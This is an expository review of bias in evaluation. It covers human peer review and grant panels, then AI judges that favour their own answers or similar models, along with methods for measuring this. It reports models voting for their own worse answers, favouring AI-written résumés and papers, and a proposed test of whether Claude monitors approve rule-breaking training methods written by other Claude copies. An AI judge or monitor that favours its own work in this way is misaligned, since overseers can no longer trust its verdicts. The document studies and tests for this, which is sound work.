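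Teplitskiy and colleagues tested for schools of thought by comparing scores from reviewers at different distances from the author in the co-authorship network. A reviewer who has published with an author (distance 1) may gain if that author does well, but a co-author's co-author (distance 2) has about as little to gain as a more distant reviewer. If nepotism caused the bonus, scores should therefore drop between distances 1 and 2 and then level off. Instead, they kept falling, with reviewers at distance 2 scoring the same manuscript 0.144 points lower than co-authors did, and reviewers at distance 3 or more scoring it 0.232 points lower. The second drop, of 0.088 points, was statistically indistinguishable from the first. We would expect this pattern if researchers pick up assumptions from the people they work with, because agreement would then fade gradually along the network.

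The researchers call this argument only suggestive. A co-author's co-author may be a friend or a former colleague, and publication records miss such ties. At the time, authors could also suggest reviewers, and they had suggested more than half of the co-authors who reviewed them but a smaller share of the more distant reviewers. Authors presumably name people they expect to be kind, so part of the pattern may come from their choices, which the main analysis does not control for. In later rounds, when reviewers could read each other's reports, co-authors scored papers 0.30 points higher than reviewers at distance 2 did. In the other comparisons, however, the more distant reviewers gave slightly higher scores, which neither nepotism nor schools of thought would predict.

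The study also had no independent measure of whether a manuscript was valid, so it can't show which reviewers were right. The same gap of 0.232 points would appear if co-authors were too generous, if distant reviewers were too harsh, or if both were somewhat wrong. Close reviewers may have understood an unusual method that others misread. The scores show that the verdict depends partly on how close the reviewer is to the author, but they don't show that close reviewers approve flawed work.

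Studies of economics journals leave the same question open. In *Clubs and Networks in Economics Reviewing*, Carrell, Figlio and Lusher (2024) examined nearly 8,000 submissions to the *Journal of Human Resources* over 12 years, using statistical controls because editors don't assign papers at random. They found that reviewers' recommendations depended partly on whether author and reviewer had attended the same doctoral programme or worked together. Authors with such ties to the editor were also more likely to pass the editor's first screening. Laband and Piette (1994) reported that articles whose authors had an institutional tie to the editor later received about four more citations on average than other articles, which suggests that connections can also help editors find good work.

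### Measuring quality by what came later

To separate bias from better knowledge, a researcher needs some measure of how good the rejected proposals were. The economist Danielle Li built one for proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, concluded that reviewers are both better informed and more biased about proposals in their own area. An earlier draft, Li (2013), *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, describes the method in detail. It covers 93,558 applications between 1992 and 2005 for the R01, the standard NIH project grant, which averaged $1.7 million. The NIH funded about a quarter of them.

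Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But good scientists get more citations, so an applicant whom several committee members have cited is probably better than one whom none of them has cited. A simple comparison would therefore not separate closeness from quality.

Li got round this by using the difference between permanent and temporary committee members. A committee usually has 15 to 30 permanent members, who serve for four years, and the NIH calls in 10 to 20 temporary members as needed. The two groups have similar scientific records, but permanent members have more influence and make up most of the reviewers who first assess an application. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of members. Suppose three members have cited each of two applicants, but two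 of the first applicant's three are permanent and only one of the second's is. The citations are an equally good sign of quality for both, but the first applicant has more influential people close to her work. If she does better, their influence is the likely reason.

The comparison assumes that applicants cited by permanent members are, on average, as good as those cited by temporary members. Later citations give this some support. Among applicants whom exactly one member had cited, work connected with the application later drew an average of 11.4 citations if that member was permanent and 10.3 if the member was temporary, a difference that could easily be chance. Li also compared the same applicant's results at different meetings, which doesn't rely on the distinction between permanent and temporary members.

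According to Teplitskiy and colleagues, the published study found that each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of funding by 2.2%. The study's draft gave 3.1% and called this equivalent to a quarter of a standard deviation in the application's quality. Taken literally, a 2.2% increase would raise a 25% chance to about 25.6%, but if the figure means percentage points, the chance would rise to 27.2%. Both readings give the effect of having a permanent member who had cited the applicant instead of a temporary member who had. If temporary members also favour work near their own, the full advantage of having a reviewer who works in a similar area is larger.

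Li then had to find out how much of this advantage the applicants deserved. R01 applicants have to present so many preliminary results that much of the research is often nearly complete when they apply. As Li explained in Kellogg Insight's *when the experts are biased*, people tend to publish that research even if they don't get the grant. She therefore looked for papers by each applicant on the same topic, matching words in the papers' titles and abstracts with words in the application's title. For example, she could link an application about traumatic brain injury and marrow stromal cells to a paper about treating brain-injured rats with such cells. She measured the application's quality by the citations these papers later received.

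She counted only papers that appeared within a year of the review. Grant money takes months to arrive and a paper takes months more to appear, so the grant probably didn't pay for these papers. Without the limit, a favoured applicant could have used the money to publish more, and the favour would have looked deserved.

With this measure, Li could estimate an equation that, in simplified form, is

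P = a + bQ + cR + dQR

where P is the chance of funding, Q is the application's quality and R is its closeness to the reviewers. The coefficient b gives the effect of quality when no reviewer is close. Bias appears in c, which raises or lowers the chances of all close applications regardless of quality. Better information appears in d. If close reviewers can judge quality more accurately, their presence should help strong applications and hurt weak ones. The full version also allows for how selective funding is.

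The following invented figures show how the two effects combine.

| Committee | Weak application | Average application | Strong application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No close reviewer | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Close reviewer with bias only | 22% | 27% | 32% |
| Close reviewer with better information only | 17% | 25% | 33% |
| Close reviewer with both | 19% | 27% | 35% |

In the bottom row, a strong application gains five percentage points from having a close reviewer, with three coming from better information and two from favouritism. Someone who looked only at strong applications could mistake the whole gain for favouritism. A weak application does slightly worse with a close reviewer than with strangers, even though the close reviewer is biased in its favour.

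Li found evidence of both bias and expertise. Close applications had an advantage that their quality didn't explain, but the correlation that indicates expertise was also over 50% higher for applicants who worked in the same area as at least one permanent member. In the draft, Li estimates that the quality of NIH-funded research would fall by 2 to 3% if committees treated these applications like unrelated ones. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss from excluding closely linked reviewers at around 3%. In the published abstract, Li writes cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

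The result depends on citations being a fair measure of quality. Li acknowledges that established scientists may attract citations because they are established, which would make favouritism towards them look justified. A mistaken assumption shared by a whole field causes a similar problem, because the field's members will cite papers that rest on it, and a reviewer who backed those papers will look well informed. Li's method can therefore detect reviewers who depart from the field's later opinion, but not errors in that opinion. This problem would be worse in a field as small as alignment, where many of the later citations would come from the panel members.

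### Evaluators who were harder on their own field

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports a large experiment in which evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The team worked with a US medical school that was about to award grants for research on endocrine disease, and recruited 142 of its researchers as evaluators, some of whom had never published on the disease. Each evaluator rated the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10. There were 150 short proposals and 2,130 scores in all. Evaluators and applicants did not know each other's names, and evaluators did not know who else was scoring.

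A trained librarian tagged every proposal with terms from the standard index of medical research. The researchers compared these terms with those on each evaluator's own papers and ranked the evaluator-proposal pairs from closest to most distant. In their strictest analysis, which controls for each proposal's overall standing and each evaluator's overall generosity, evaluators gave scores 0.86 points higher in the most distant pairing than in the closest. A less strict analysis put the difference at 1.10 points. Evaluators who had never published on the disease scored proposals 0.37 points higher than those who had. These differences are substantial, since the standard deviation of the scores was 1.7 points once the researchers had removed the differences between proposals and between evaluators.

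This evidence is stronger than that from *PLOS ONE* in one respect. Because assignment was random, neither an editor's choice of reviewer nor an author's suggestion can explain the lower scores, so closeness itself probably caused them. But the researchers did not know how good the proposals were, so they could not show whether the specialists were too harsh or the other reviewers too generous.

Boudreau and colleagues think specialists gave lower scores because they noticed more faults. Most doctors can see why a better treatment for a disease would be valuable, but it may take a specialist to see that the proposed experiment cannot work. If merits are easier to see than faults, extra knowledge will lower the average score even without ill will. The researchers also considered rivalry, reasoning that self-interested evaluators should treat proposals near their own work and conventional proposals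 alike, because both are close to existing research. But evaluators marked down both the proposals nearest to their own work and the most novel ones. This does not rule out rivalry, since a competitor in one's own specialty is a greater threat than a conventional project elsewhere.

The researchers also measured novelty, calling a proposal novel if it combined index terms that had rarely or never appeared together in the medical literature. The most novel proposals received markedly lower scores, and an evaluator's distance from the proposal did not change this. Reviewers can therefore be strict with their own specialty and still prefer work that resembles what their whole profession already does. However, the researchers could not assign novelty at random, and they could not rule out that highly novel proposals are worse on average.

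### Accurate criticism and excessive praise

A higher or lower average score does not show whether specialists judge well. In a working paper, *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) compared scores with later outcomes, using 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder, from 2012 to 2018. They used language models to measure how closely each proposal matched the reviewer's earlier publications. For funded projects, they tracked publications, citations and wider public attention for at least five years.

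Taken together, the reviewers' scores were a poor predictor of how funded projects turned out. Only specialists' scores predicted success well. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on funding decisions, but their scores did not predict outcomes any better.

Yet the specialists also made larger errors on average in predicting how well projects would do. Their bad scores were accurate, but projects they scored very highly tended to fall well short. Part of this is unavoidable, because a project ranked at the top can only do worse than expected. But the same limit applies in reverse at the bottom, where the specialists made only small errors. Franzoni and colleagues suggest that specialists may overrate the importance of their field, deliberately promote it, or look for confirmation of what they believe. They did not test these explanations, although they found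 no sign that a liking for novel research was responsible.

The study has weaknesses that Boudreau and colleagues avoided. The foundation chose reviewers partly for their expertise, so specialists may have received proposals that were easier to judge. Nobody can observe what a rejected project would have achieved with funding. To correct for this, the researchers assumed that a reviewer's workload affects which proposals win but not how well the funded research turns out.

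Franzoni and colleagues read Li's results as showing that panels with members whose work was close to the applicant's were better at recognising strong proposals but no better at recognising weak ones. If specialists' objections are usually right but their approval is less reliable, some weak proposals must be getting through without an objection. This could happen because specialists share an applicant's error or because they are deliberately promoting their field.

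### Why closeness raises some scores and lowers others

The studies measure different kinds of closeness. Boudreau and colleagues compared topics, while Teplitskiy and colleagues looked at co-authorship. Two scientists who have argued for years about the same hormone would count as close by the first measure, but distant by the second if they had never published together or shared co-authors. Li used citations, which fall between these measures because people cite their opponents as well as their allies.

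The range of reviewers also differed. Boudreau and colleagues deliberately included people from outside the field, while journal editors look for reviewers who already know the subject. Suppose a proposal has ten faults, four of which follow from an assumption that only the author's school makes. A specialist from that school notices the other six, a specialist from a rival school notices all ten, and a scientist from another field notices two. The same reviewers could therefore make specialists look harsher in an experiment that compares them with outsiders, and make the author's own school look kinder at a journal where nearly all reviewers are specialists.

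Review conditions may also matter. The medical school's evaluators worked alone and did not know whose proposals they were reading, so they could not help a friend or rely on an applicant's reputation. NIH reviewers knew the applicants and discussed the stronger applications in committee before they voted. A specialist who would give a proposal a modest score in private might still defend it against colleagues from other fields. Boudreau and colleagues say that these committee dynamics and the reviewers' knowledge of applicants' names make Li's results hard to compare with their own. However, hiding names may not change much, since experiments at journals have found that it has small and inconsistent effects.

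The reviewers also answered different questions. *PLOS ONE* reviewers decided whether completed work was valid, while the medical school asked its reviewers how much impact an untested idea might have. A specialist may accept that a study is sound and still expect it to achieve little.

The explanation based on topics and schools fits the published results, but it needs a direct test. For that, researchers would have to record each reviewer's topic and school separately and use proposals whose faults they already know.

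## Testing whether an AI judge favours its own output

Researchers can control an experiment on an AI judge much more tightly than one on a review panel. They can give the same judge thousands of pairs of answers, pick questions with known solutions, and change the order of the answers or the names attached to them. This lets them separate favouritism from good judgement, although the early experiments didn't do so.

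### The news-summary experiment

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 favour their own news summaries. Each model summarised 1,000 articles from each of two collections. Every article also had a summary written by a person. Each model then compared its own summary with one by a person or another model, without being told who wrote which, and chose the better one. The models tended to favour their own summaries, most strongly over those written by people.

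The researchers had no human ratings to show which summaries were better, but they could still detect errors in the models' judgments. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own 60% of the time. These shares add up to 130%, so the two models can't both be right. The total doesn't show which one is wrong, and it would also exceed 100% if each model wrote in the style it liked best.

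Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models prefer their own summaries because they recognise them. When shown two summaries, GPT-4 identified the one it had written 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to pick out their own summaries, which raised accuracy above 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same relationship.

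Panickssery and colleagues also checked whether the training had simply made the summaries better, but judges slightly preferred the summaries that the models wrote before training. The team says the correlation still doesn't prove that recognition causes preference. A familiar style might make a text both easier to recognise and more appealing.

The raw preference is even weaker evidence of bias, since GPT-4 is a stronger model than Llama 2 and may prefer its own summaries because they are better. Swapping the order of the two summaries changed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%. The researchers averaged the two orders, but Llama 2 reversed its choice so often that it had little preference left to measure.

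### The test as a procedure

Later researchers added the controls that this experiment lacked. Someone who wants to test an AI judge can now proceed as follows:

1. Choose questions with answers that a program or trusted grader can check, and collect answers from the judge, a rival model and several other models. The known answers show when the judge deserves to win.
2. Remove the authors' names, because a name alone can change the verdict.
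3. Ask for each verdict twice, reversing the order of the answers, and average the results. This cancels any preference for whichever answer comes first.
4. Set aside the questions on which the judge's answer beat the rival's, since a vote for its own answer there is correct.
5. On the remaining questions, replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that also lost to the rival, and ask again. This shows how often the judge backs a poor answer that it did not write.
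6. Subtract the second result from the first, question by question, and test whether the average difference is above zero. This allows for some questions being harder than others and shows whether chance could explain the result.

In the news-summary experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name on one of the two collections, even after the researchers swapped the names. On the other collection, and for Llama 2, swapping made no clear difference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* extends this to ten models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and finds that labels can bias judges in both directions. If a tester leaves the names in, the test therefore partly measures how the judge reacts to them.

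### Deserved and undeserved votes

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, compare their own answers with those of seven other models on questions with known answers. (This is a different team from the one that tested automated alignment researchers.) The questions came from three benchmarks: MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions testing factual knowledge) and MBPP+ (short programming tasks). To measure how well the models judged, the researchers looked only at questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct.

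Models that answered more questions correctly were also better judges. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 in factual knowledge and 0.90 in programming. The better models also voted for their own answers more often, and those answers were usually correct. When Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model, voted for its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct 97% of the time.

However, when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the rival was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time in factual knowledge. These figures are compatible with the 97% because the model was rarely wrong. Suppose a judge answers 96 of 100 questions correctly and chooses its own answer on all 96, as well as on three of the four it got wrong. When it chooses its own answer, it is correct about 97% of the time, but it misses three of its four mistakes. The share of mistakes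 missed matters more to anyone relying on the judge to catch errors.

Roytburg and colleagues put this distinction into a formula. Let A be the share of questions on which the judge's answer is better than the rival's. D is its deserved self-preference, the average probability that it votes for its own answer when that answer is better, and U is its undeserved self-preference, the same probability when its answer is worse. Overall, the judge votes for itself with probability AD + (1 − A)U. Subtracting A, the share of votes it deserves, gives

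Bias = (1 − A)U − A(1 − D)

The first term is the undeserved credit the judge gives its own answers, and the second is the deserved credit it withholds from them. If A is 0.60, U is 0.40 and D is 0.85, the bias is (0.40 × 0.40) − (0.60 × 0.15) = 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07.

The total can hide a serious problem. If D were 0.73 instead of 0.85, the total bias would be close to zero, but the judge would still prefer its own worse answers just as often. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on U.

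Their figures aren't interchangeable with those of Chen and colleagues, who counted final verdicts. Roytburg and colleagues used the probability the model assigned to each possible vote, and could include only questions for which they found a matching answer from another model. On mathematics, they put Qwen2.5-72B's undeserved self-preference at 54%, while Chen and colleagues reported 86%.

### An equally wrong answer from another model

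To separate self-preference from poor judgement, the procedure uses a matched answer from another model that lost to the same rival on the same question. In mathematics, for example, the judge's answer and the matched answer would both be wrong while the rival's was right. If several models gave suitable answers, Roytburg and colleagues averaged the judge's votes for them.

Suppose the judge in the example gives the matched answers an average vote of 0.35. Then only 0.05 of its 0.40 undeserved self-preference is due to the answer being its own. Because the judge loses on 40% of questions, this adds 0.02 to its bias over the whole set. The apparent bias was 0.07, so most of it would remain even if the judge treated its own poor answers like anyone else's.

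The final step is a paired t-test. For each lost question, the tester subtracts the vote for the matched answer from the vote for the judge's own answer. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. If the average is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.20, then 100 questions give a standard error of 0.02 and a statistic of 2.5. If the judge had no favouritism, a statistic at least this large would occur less than 1% of the time. With 25 questions, the statistic falls to 1.25 and the chance rises to about 11%.

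The test uses only questions the judge loses, so a judge that wins 60% of the time needs 250 questions to provide 100 usable ones. Stronger judges are harder to test because they lose less often. Roytburg and colleagues had only 20 usable mathematics problems for Qwen2.5-72B. Testing a more capable model therefore requires harder questions.

Matching is imperfect because an answer can lose by a little or a lot. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis without matched answers from the judge's own model family, then with only those that reached the same wrong final answer, and then with only those from models of similar overall accuracy. The results stayed broadly the same, though the last two versions were less precise. They also found that, on questions a judge had lost, it was about as uncertain when judging its own answer as when judging another model's. This suggests that much of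 the difficulty comes from the question.

The method isolates the effect of authorship by subtracting everything else, including any tendency to accept another model's wrong answer because the judge would make the same mistake. A judge could therefore pass this test and still review similar models poorly, so its ability to review them needs a separate test.

A tester could apply the same approach to the Claude monitors that screen training methods written by other copies of Claude. The tester would collect methods that break the rules, some written by Claude and some by another company's model, and match them by which rule they break and how well they hide it. If the monitors approved Claude's methods more often, the likely reason would be authorship or a similarity closely related to it.

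### Which judges still favoured themselves

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier experiments with this control, using 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 queries. The datasets included the three benchmarks above, the two collections of news summaries, and others covering instruction-following, truthfulness, translation and reading comprehension. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

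The results varied widely by task. In mathematics, two of 11 judges still showed significant self-preference, compared with seven in factual knowledge and seven in programming. All three judges tested on translation and truthfulness showed it on both tasks.

| Judge | Task | Vote for own worse answer | Vote for matched answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
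| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Factual knowledge | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Truthfulness | 28.9% | 16.6% | +12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Programming | 25.8% | 15.5% | +10.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Reading comprehension | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Factual knowledge | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |
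| GPT-3.5 | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 46.8% | 69.0% | −22.2 |

Larger models tended to keep more of their self-preference. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the difference on factual knowledge rose steadily from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. Roytburg and colleagues were surprised to find so much self-preference on multiple-choice questions. They suggest that training may lead models to favour particular ways of arguing, but they didn't test this.

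The control also changed which judges looked worst. In programming, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest rates of voting for its own worse answers, but it had the largest difference after the researchers subtracted its votes for matched answers. Someone choosing a judge by the raw rate might have picked this model for the wrong reason.

The last two rows come from a repeat of the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave less support to their own losing summaries than to other models' losing summaries, so the repeat did not reproduce the original finding on this measure. But the negative figures don't show that these models underrate their own work, because another language model, GPT-5.2, judged which summary was better. The summaries matched with GPT-4's also came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, and some of them may have lost only narrowly.

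Other subjective tasks have a similar weakness. For instruction-following, truthfulness and translation, the researchers took the majority verdict of three language models as correct. The three agreed reasonably well, with a kappa of 0.60 to 0.68 (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but they could share a bias. The results for mathematics and programming don't depend on any model's verdict.

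The control also matters when assessing remedies. Chen and colleagues found that models voted for their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned in writing before voting. When Roytburg and colleagues compared these votes with votes for matched answers, the benefit was inconsistent, so reasoning can improve a model's judging overall without reducing its bias towards its own answers. With reasoning, the gap between the two fell from 23.3 points to 9.7 for Llama 3.3 70B on factual knowledge, but rose from −2.8 to 18.4 for Qwen2.5-14B on mathematics.

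### What the 89.6% figure measures

Roytburg and colleagues describe the study's most quoted number, 89.6%, in several incompatible ways. In the full paper's abstract, they describe it as a possible reduction in measurement error. In the introduction, it is the average share of measured self-preference that comes from the judge's uncertainty. In the abstract on the conference website, they connect it with the findings that remained significant. In a summary there for general readers, they say that true self-preference was absent in 89.6% of reported instances.

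The published results support the introduction's description. For each judge and task, the researchers calculated the percentage by which undeserved self-preference fell when they subtracted the vote for the matched answer. In the worked example, it fell from 0.40 to 0.05, or by 87.5%. The plain average of these percentages over the 50 combinations of judge and task, excluding the news summaries, is 89.6%.

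On average, matched answers received about 90% as much undeserved support as the judge's own. About half of the findings remained significant, so the figure doesn't mean that favouritism was absent in 90% of cases. The fall also varied between judges. It was 64% for Llama 3.3 70B on factual knowledge and 167% for Llama 3.2 3B, which preferred the matched answers. Falls of more than 100% raise the average.

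### Tests on newer models

Most judges in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, but *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the study of medical questions, covers several models from 2026. In that study, eight judges ranked and scored answers that included their own, and the researchers compared how each judge rated its own answers with how the other judges rated them.

| Judge | Places higher than others ranked it | Extra score it gave itself | Own answer's win rate, by its own verdict | Average rank from all eight judges |
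|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% | 4.30 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% | 3.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% | 1.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% | 4.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% | 4.39 |

The evidence of bias is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for Claude Opus 5, although Opus 5 looks the most biased by win rate. Opus 5 preferred its own answer almost every time, but the eight judges together also ranked it first in 69.3% of judgments, so much of this preference may be deserved. The figures imply that GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own answers between first and second on average, while the other judges placed them between fourth and fifth.

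An AI judge's measured preference for its own output depends heavily on whether it scores or ranks the answers. Claude Opus 5 gave itself almost no extra score but ranked itself nearly a full place higher than the other judges did. That was about as much as it could gain, because they already put it around second. A ranking turns a tiny preference between two good answers into a full place. Claude Sonnet 5 also ranked itself higher than others did, but it scored itself slightly lower. Tests of an AI judge should therefore use the same form of verdict as the real process.

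The comparison also relies on the other judges being right. GPT-5.6 Sol may have noticed medical points that the rest missed, or it may have repeated a mistake from its own answer when judging. Known answers would help separate these explanations.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI judges, measures how much more a judge prefers an answer than people do, then subtracts the same excess for six unrelated AI judges. On this measure, GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 11.5). GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 also favoured answers from older models in their own families.

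Subtracting the excess for other judges removes the effect of any preference that AI models share, such as one for a particular style. It doesn't correct for a model judging badly on the questions it answers badly, because the six other judges may do badly on different questions. The matched-answer method corrects for this by keeping the judge the same and changing the answer, so a thorough test would use both methods.

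Self-preference also appears outside text-only tasks. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), every model that judged image captions favoured its own. The preference was relatively strong for Gemini 2.5 Pro and relatively weak for GPT-4o. Giving the judge a reference caption changed the size of the preference in most cases.

### AI judges and job applications

The most detailed test in a realistic setting is *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025). It used 2,245 résumés from 24 occupations, which job seekers had written before AI writing tools became common. A model read each résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary. The same model then saw only its own summary and the original, and chose between them. The researchers told the models to keep to the usual length of the human summaries, because AI judges often favour longer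 texts.

After statistical adjustments for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, the five largest models showed a self-preference of 67% to 82%, measured as the probability of choosing the model's own summary minus the probability of choosing the human-written one. GPT-4o's 82% means it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human-written one about 9%.

Adjusting for measurable features may miss some aspects of quality, so Xu and colleagues also recruited 18 people to compare summaries. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B still favoured their own summaries even where these people preferred the human version. The preference was weaker but remained when the models had only polished the original summary.

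To estimate the practical effect, the researchers simulated shortlisting. In each pool, five candidates had two résumés each, one with a summary written by a human and one with a summary written by the judging model, and the judge had to choose four of the ten. A fair judge would pick two of each kind on average. Averaged over three judges, the AI-written versions were between 23% and 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. Some of the largest gaps were in sales and accounting.

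This is good evidence that the models preferred AI writing to human writing, but much weaker evidence that they preferred their own. The results were mixed when both summaries were AI-written. After the adjustments, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 15.5% over Llama 3.3 70B's and 12% over GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. When the human verdicts were used as the standard, none of the three models significantly preferred its own summaries. That comparison was small, and the estimate for one pair ranged from −22% to +47%.

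The experiment did not test how often GPT-4o prefers another model's summaries to human ones. If it chose DeepSeek-V3's about 91% of the time, as often as it chose its own, its self-preference would be almost entirely a preference for AI prose. The shortlisting simulation can't settle this either, because it included no summaries by other models. It measures the advantage of using the employer's model over using no model, but not over using a different one. If a funder screens applications with an AI judge, applicants who write without AI may be at a greater disadvantage than those who use a different model from the judge.

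### AI reviewers and AI-written papers

Research papers are closer to alignment proposals than résumés are, but the evidence about them is harder to interpret. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers compared AI-written and human-written papers on the same topics. The AI-written paper won 66% of the comparisons and the human-written one 26%. The reviewers accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones. These gaps could come from favouritism, but the AI-written papers could also have been better or merely more polished.

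AI reviewers also gave systematically higher ratings than human reviewers to papers in general, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026). In reviews of papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 21 of 50 by a Qwen model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by people.

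A tester could subtract the average score that AI reviewers give human-written papers from the average they give AI-written ones, do the same for human reviewers, and compare the two gaps. This removes the effect of general leniency only if leniency raises every score equally, which it may not. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) grouped papers by one human reviewer's rating, which it left out of the rest of the analysis. Reviews written entirely by AI gave substantially higher scores in every group and hardly distinguished the worst papers from the best.

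A reviewer who can't tell good papers from bad will appear to favour whichever group of authors writes worse papers. Suppose human reviewers fairly give human-written papers an average of 6 and AI-written papers an average of 5, while an AI reviewer gives every paper a 7. The AI reviewer scores human-written papers one point higher than the human reviewers do, and AI-written papers two points higher. It therefore seems to favour AI-written papers by one point, even though it treats all papers alike.

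Comparing AI-written and human-written papers of equal quality would avoid this mistake, for the same reason that using a matched answer does. Such papers are hard to find because human reviewers disagree so much that a single rating is weak evidence of a paper's quality. A tester could instead insert the same serious flaw into papers by both kinds of author and count how often the AI reviewer notices it in each group.

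## Testing whether an AI judge favours models that make the same mistakes

Leaving an AI judge out of the ranking it produces stops it from favouring its own answers, but it may still favour models that resemble it. Suppose a judge has no answer key and grades answers by whether they match its own. The judge and two other models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. Model A gives the same 20 wrong answers as the judge, while model B gets 20 different questions wrong. The judge scores A at 100% and B at 60%, although both deserve 80%.

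When a judge marks other models using its own answers as the key, a model gains a point whenever it repeats the judge's mistake and loses one whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with the answers of 71 models on a public leaderboard. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated models more accurate than itself. The underrating would be a problem when using today's models to judge more capable ones.

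A real judge may do better, because it can read the reasoning and accept an answer it would not have given. Testing whether real judges favour similar models requires an experiment and a measure of similarity.

### Error consistency and CAPA

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this. It starts from the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. If their errors were independent and their accuracies were a₁ and a₂, the expected share would be

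expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

The measure divides the excess over this figure by the largest excess possible:

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Two models with 90% accuracy would agree on 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their error consistency is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. On 1,000 questions, both models would then be wrong on 55, compared with 10 by chance.

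Error consistency doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers. If the right answer is Madrid, one model that says Paris and another that says Rome count as agreeing. Error consistency also treats a model that barely prefers an option the same as one that is certain of it. Goel and colleagues therefore developed chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. For each multiple-choice question, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. The observed agreement is the average of these sums over all questions.

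For the expected agreement, CAPA imagines two independent models. Each gives the correct option the average probability that the real model gives it, p₁ or p₂, and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong options. If every question has m options,

expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (m − 1)

CAPA then adjusts for chance with the same fraction as error consistency. A value of zero means the models agree as much as independent models would, and a negative value means they agree less.

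Suppose the two models with 90% accuracy answer questions with ten options and are always certain. The agreement expected by chance is 81.1%. If they give the same wrong answer to all 55 questions that both get wrong, CAPA is 0.52. If they give different wrong answers every time, CAPA falls to 0.23, which is still above zero because the models are both right more often than chance predicts. Error consistency is 0.5 in both cases.

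### Nine judges and 39 models

Goel and colleagues used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions in 14 fields. They kept only questions that a model could also answer without seeing the options. Each of 39 models answered every question both as multiple choice and in writing. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judges then marked the written answers right or wrong using only their own knowledge.

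All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of the difference in scores may be deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble capable judges. The researchers therefore calculated partial correlations between score and similarity, controlling for accuracy. These ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65 for three smaller judges, and all were statistically significant. Squaring them shows that similarity accounts for 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy does not explain.

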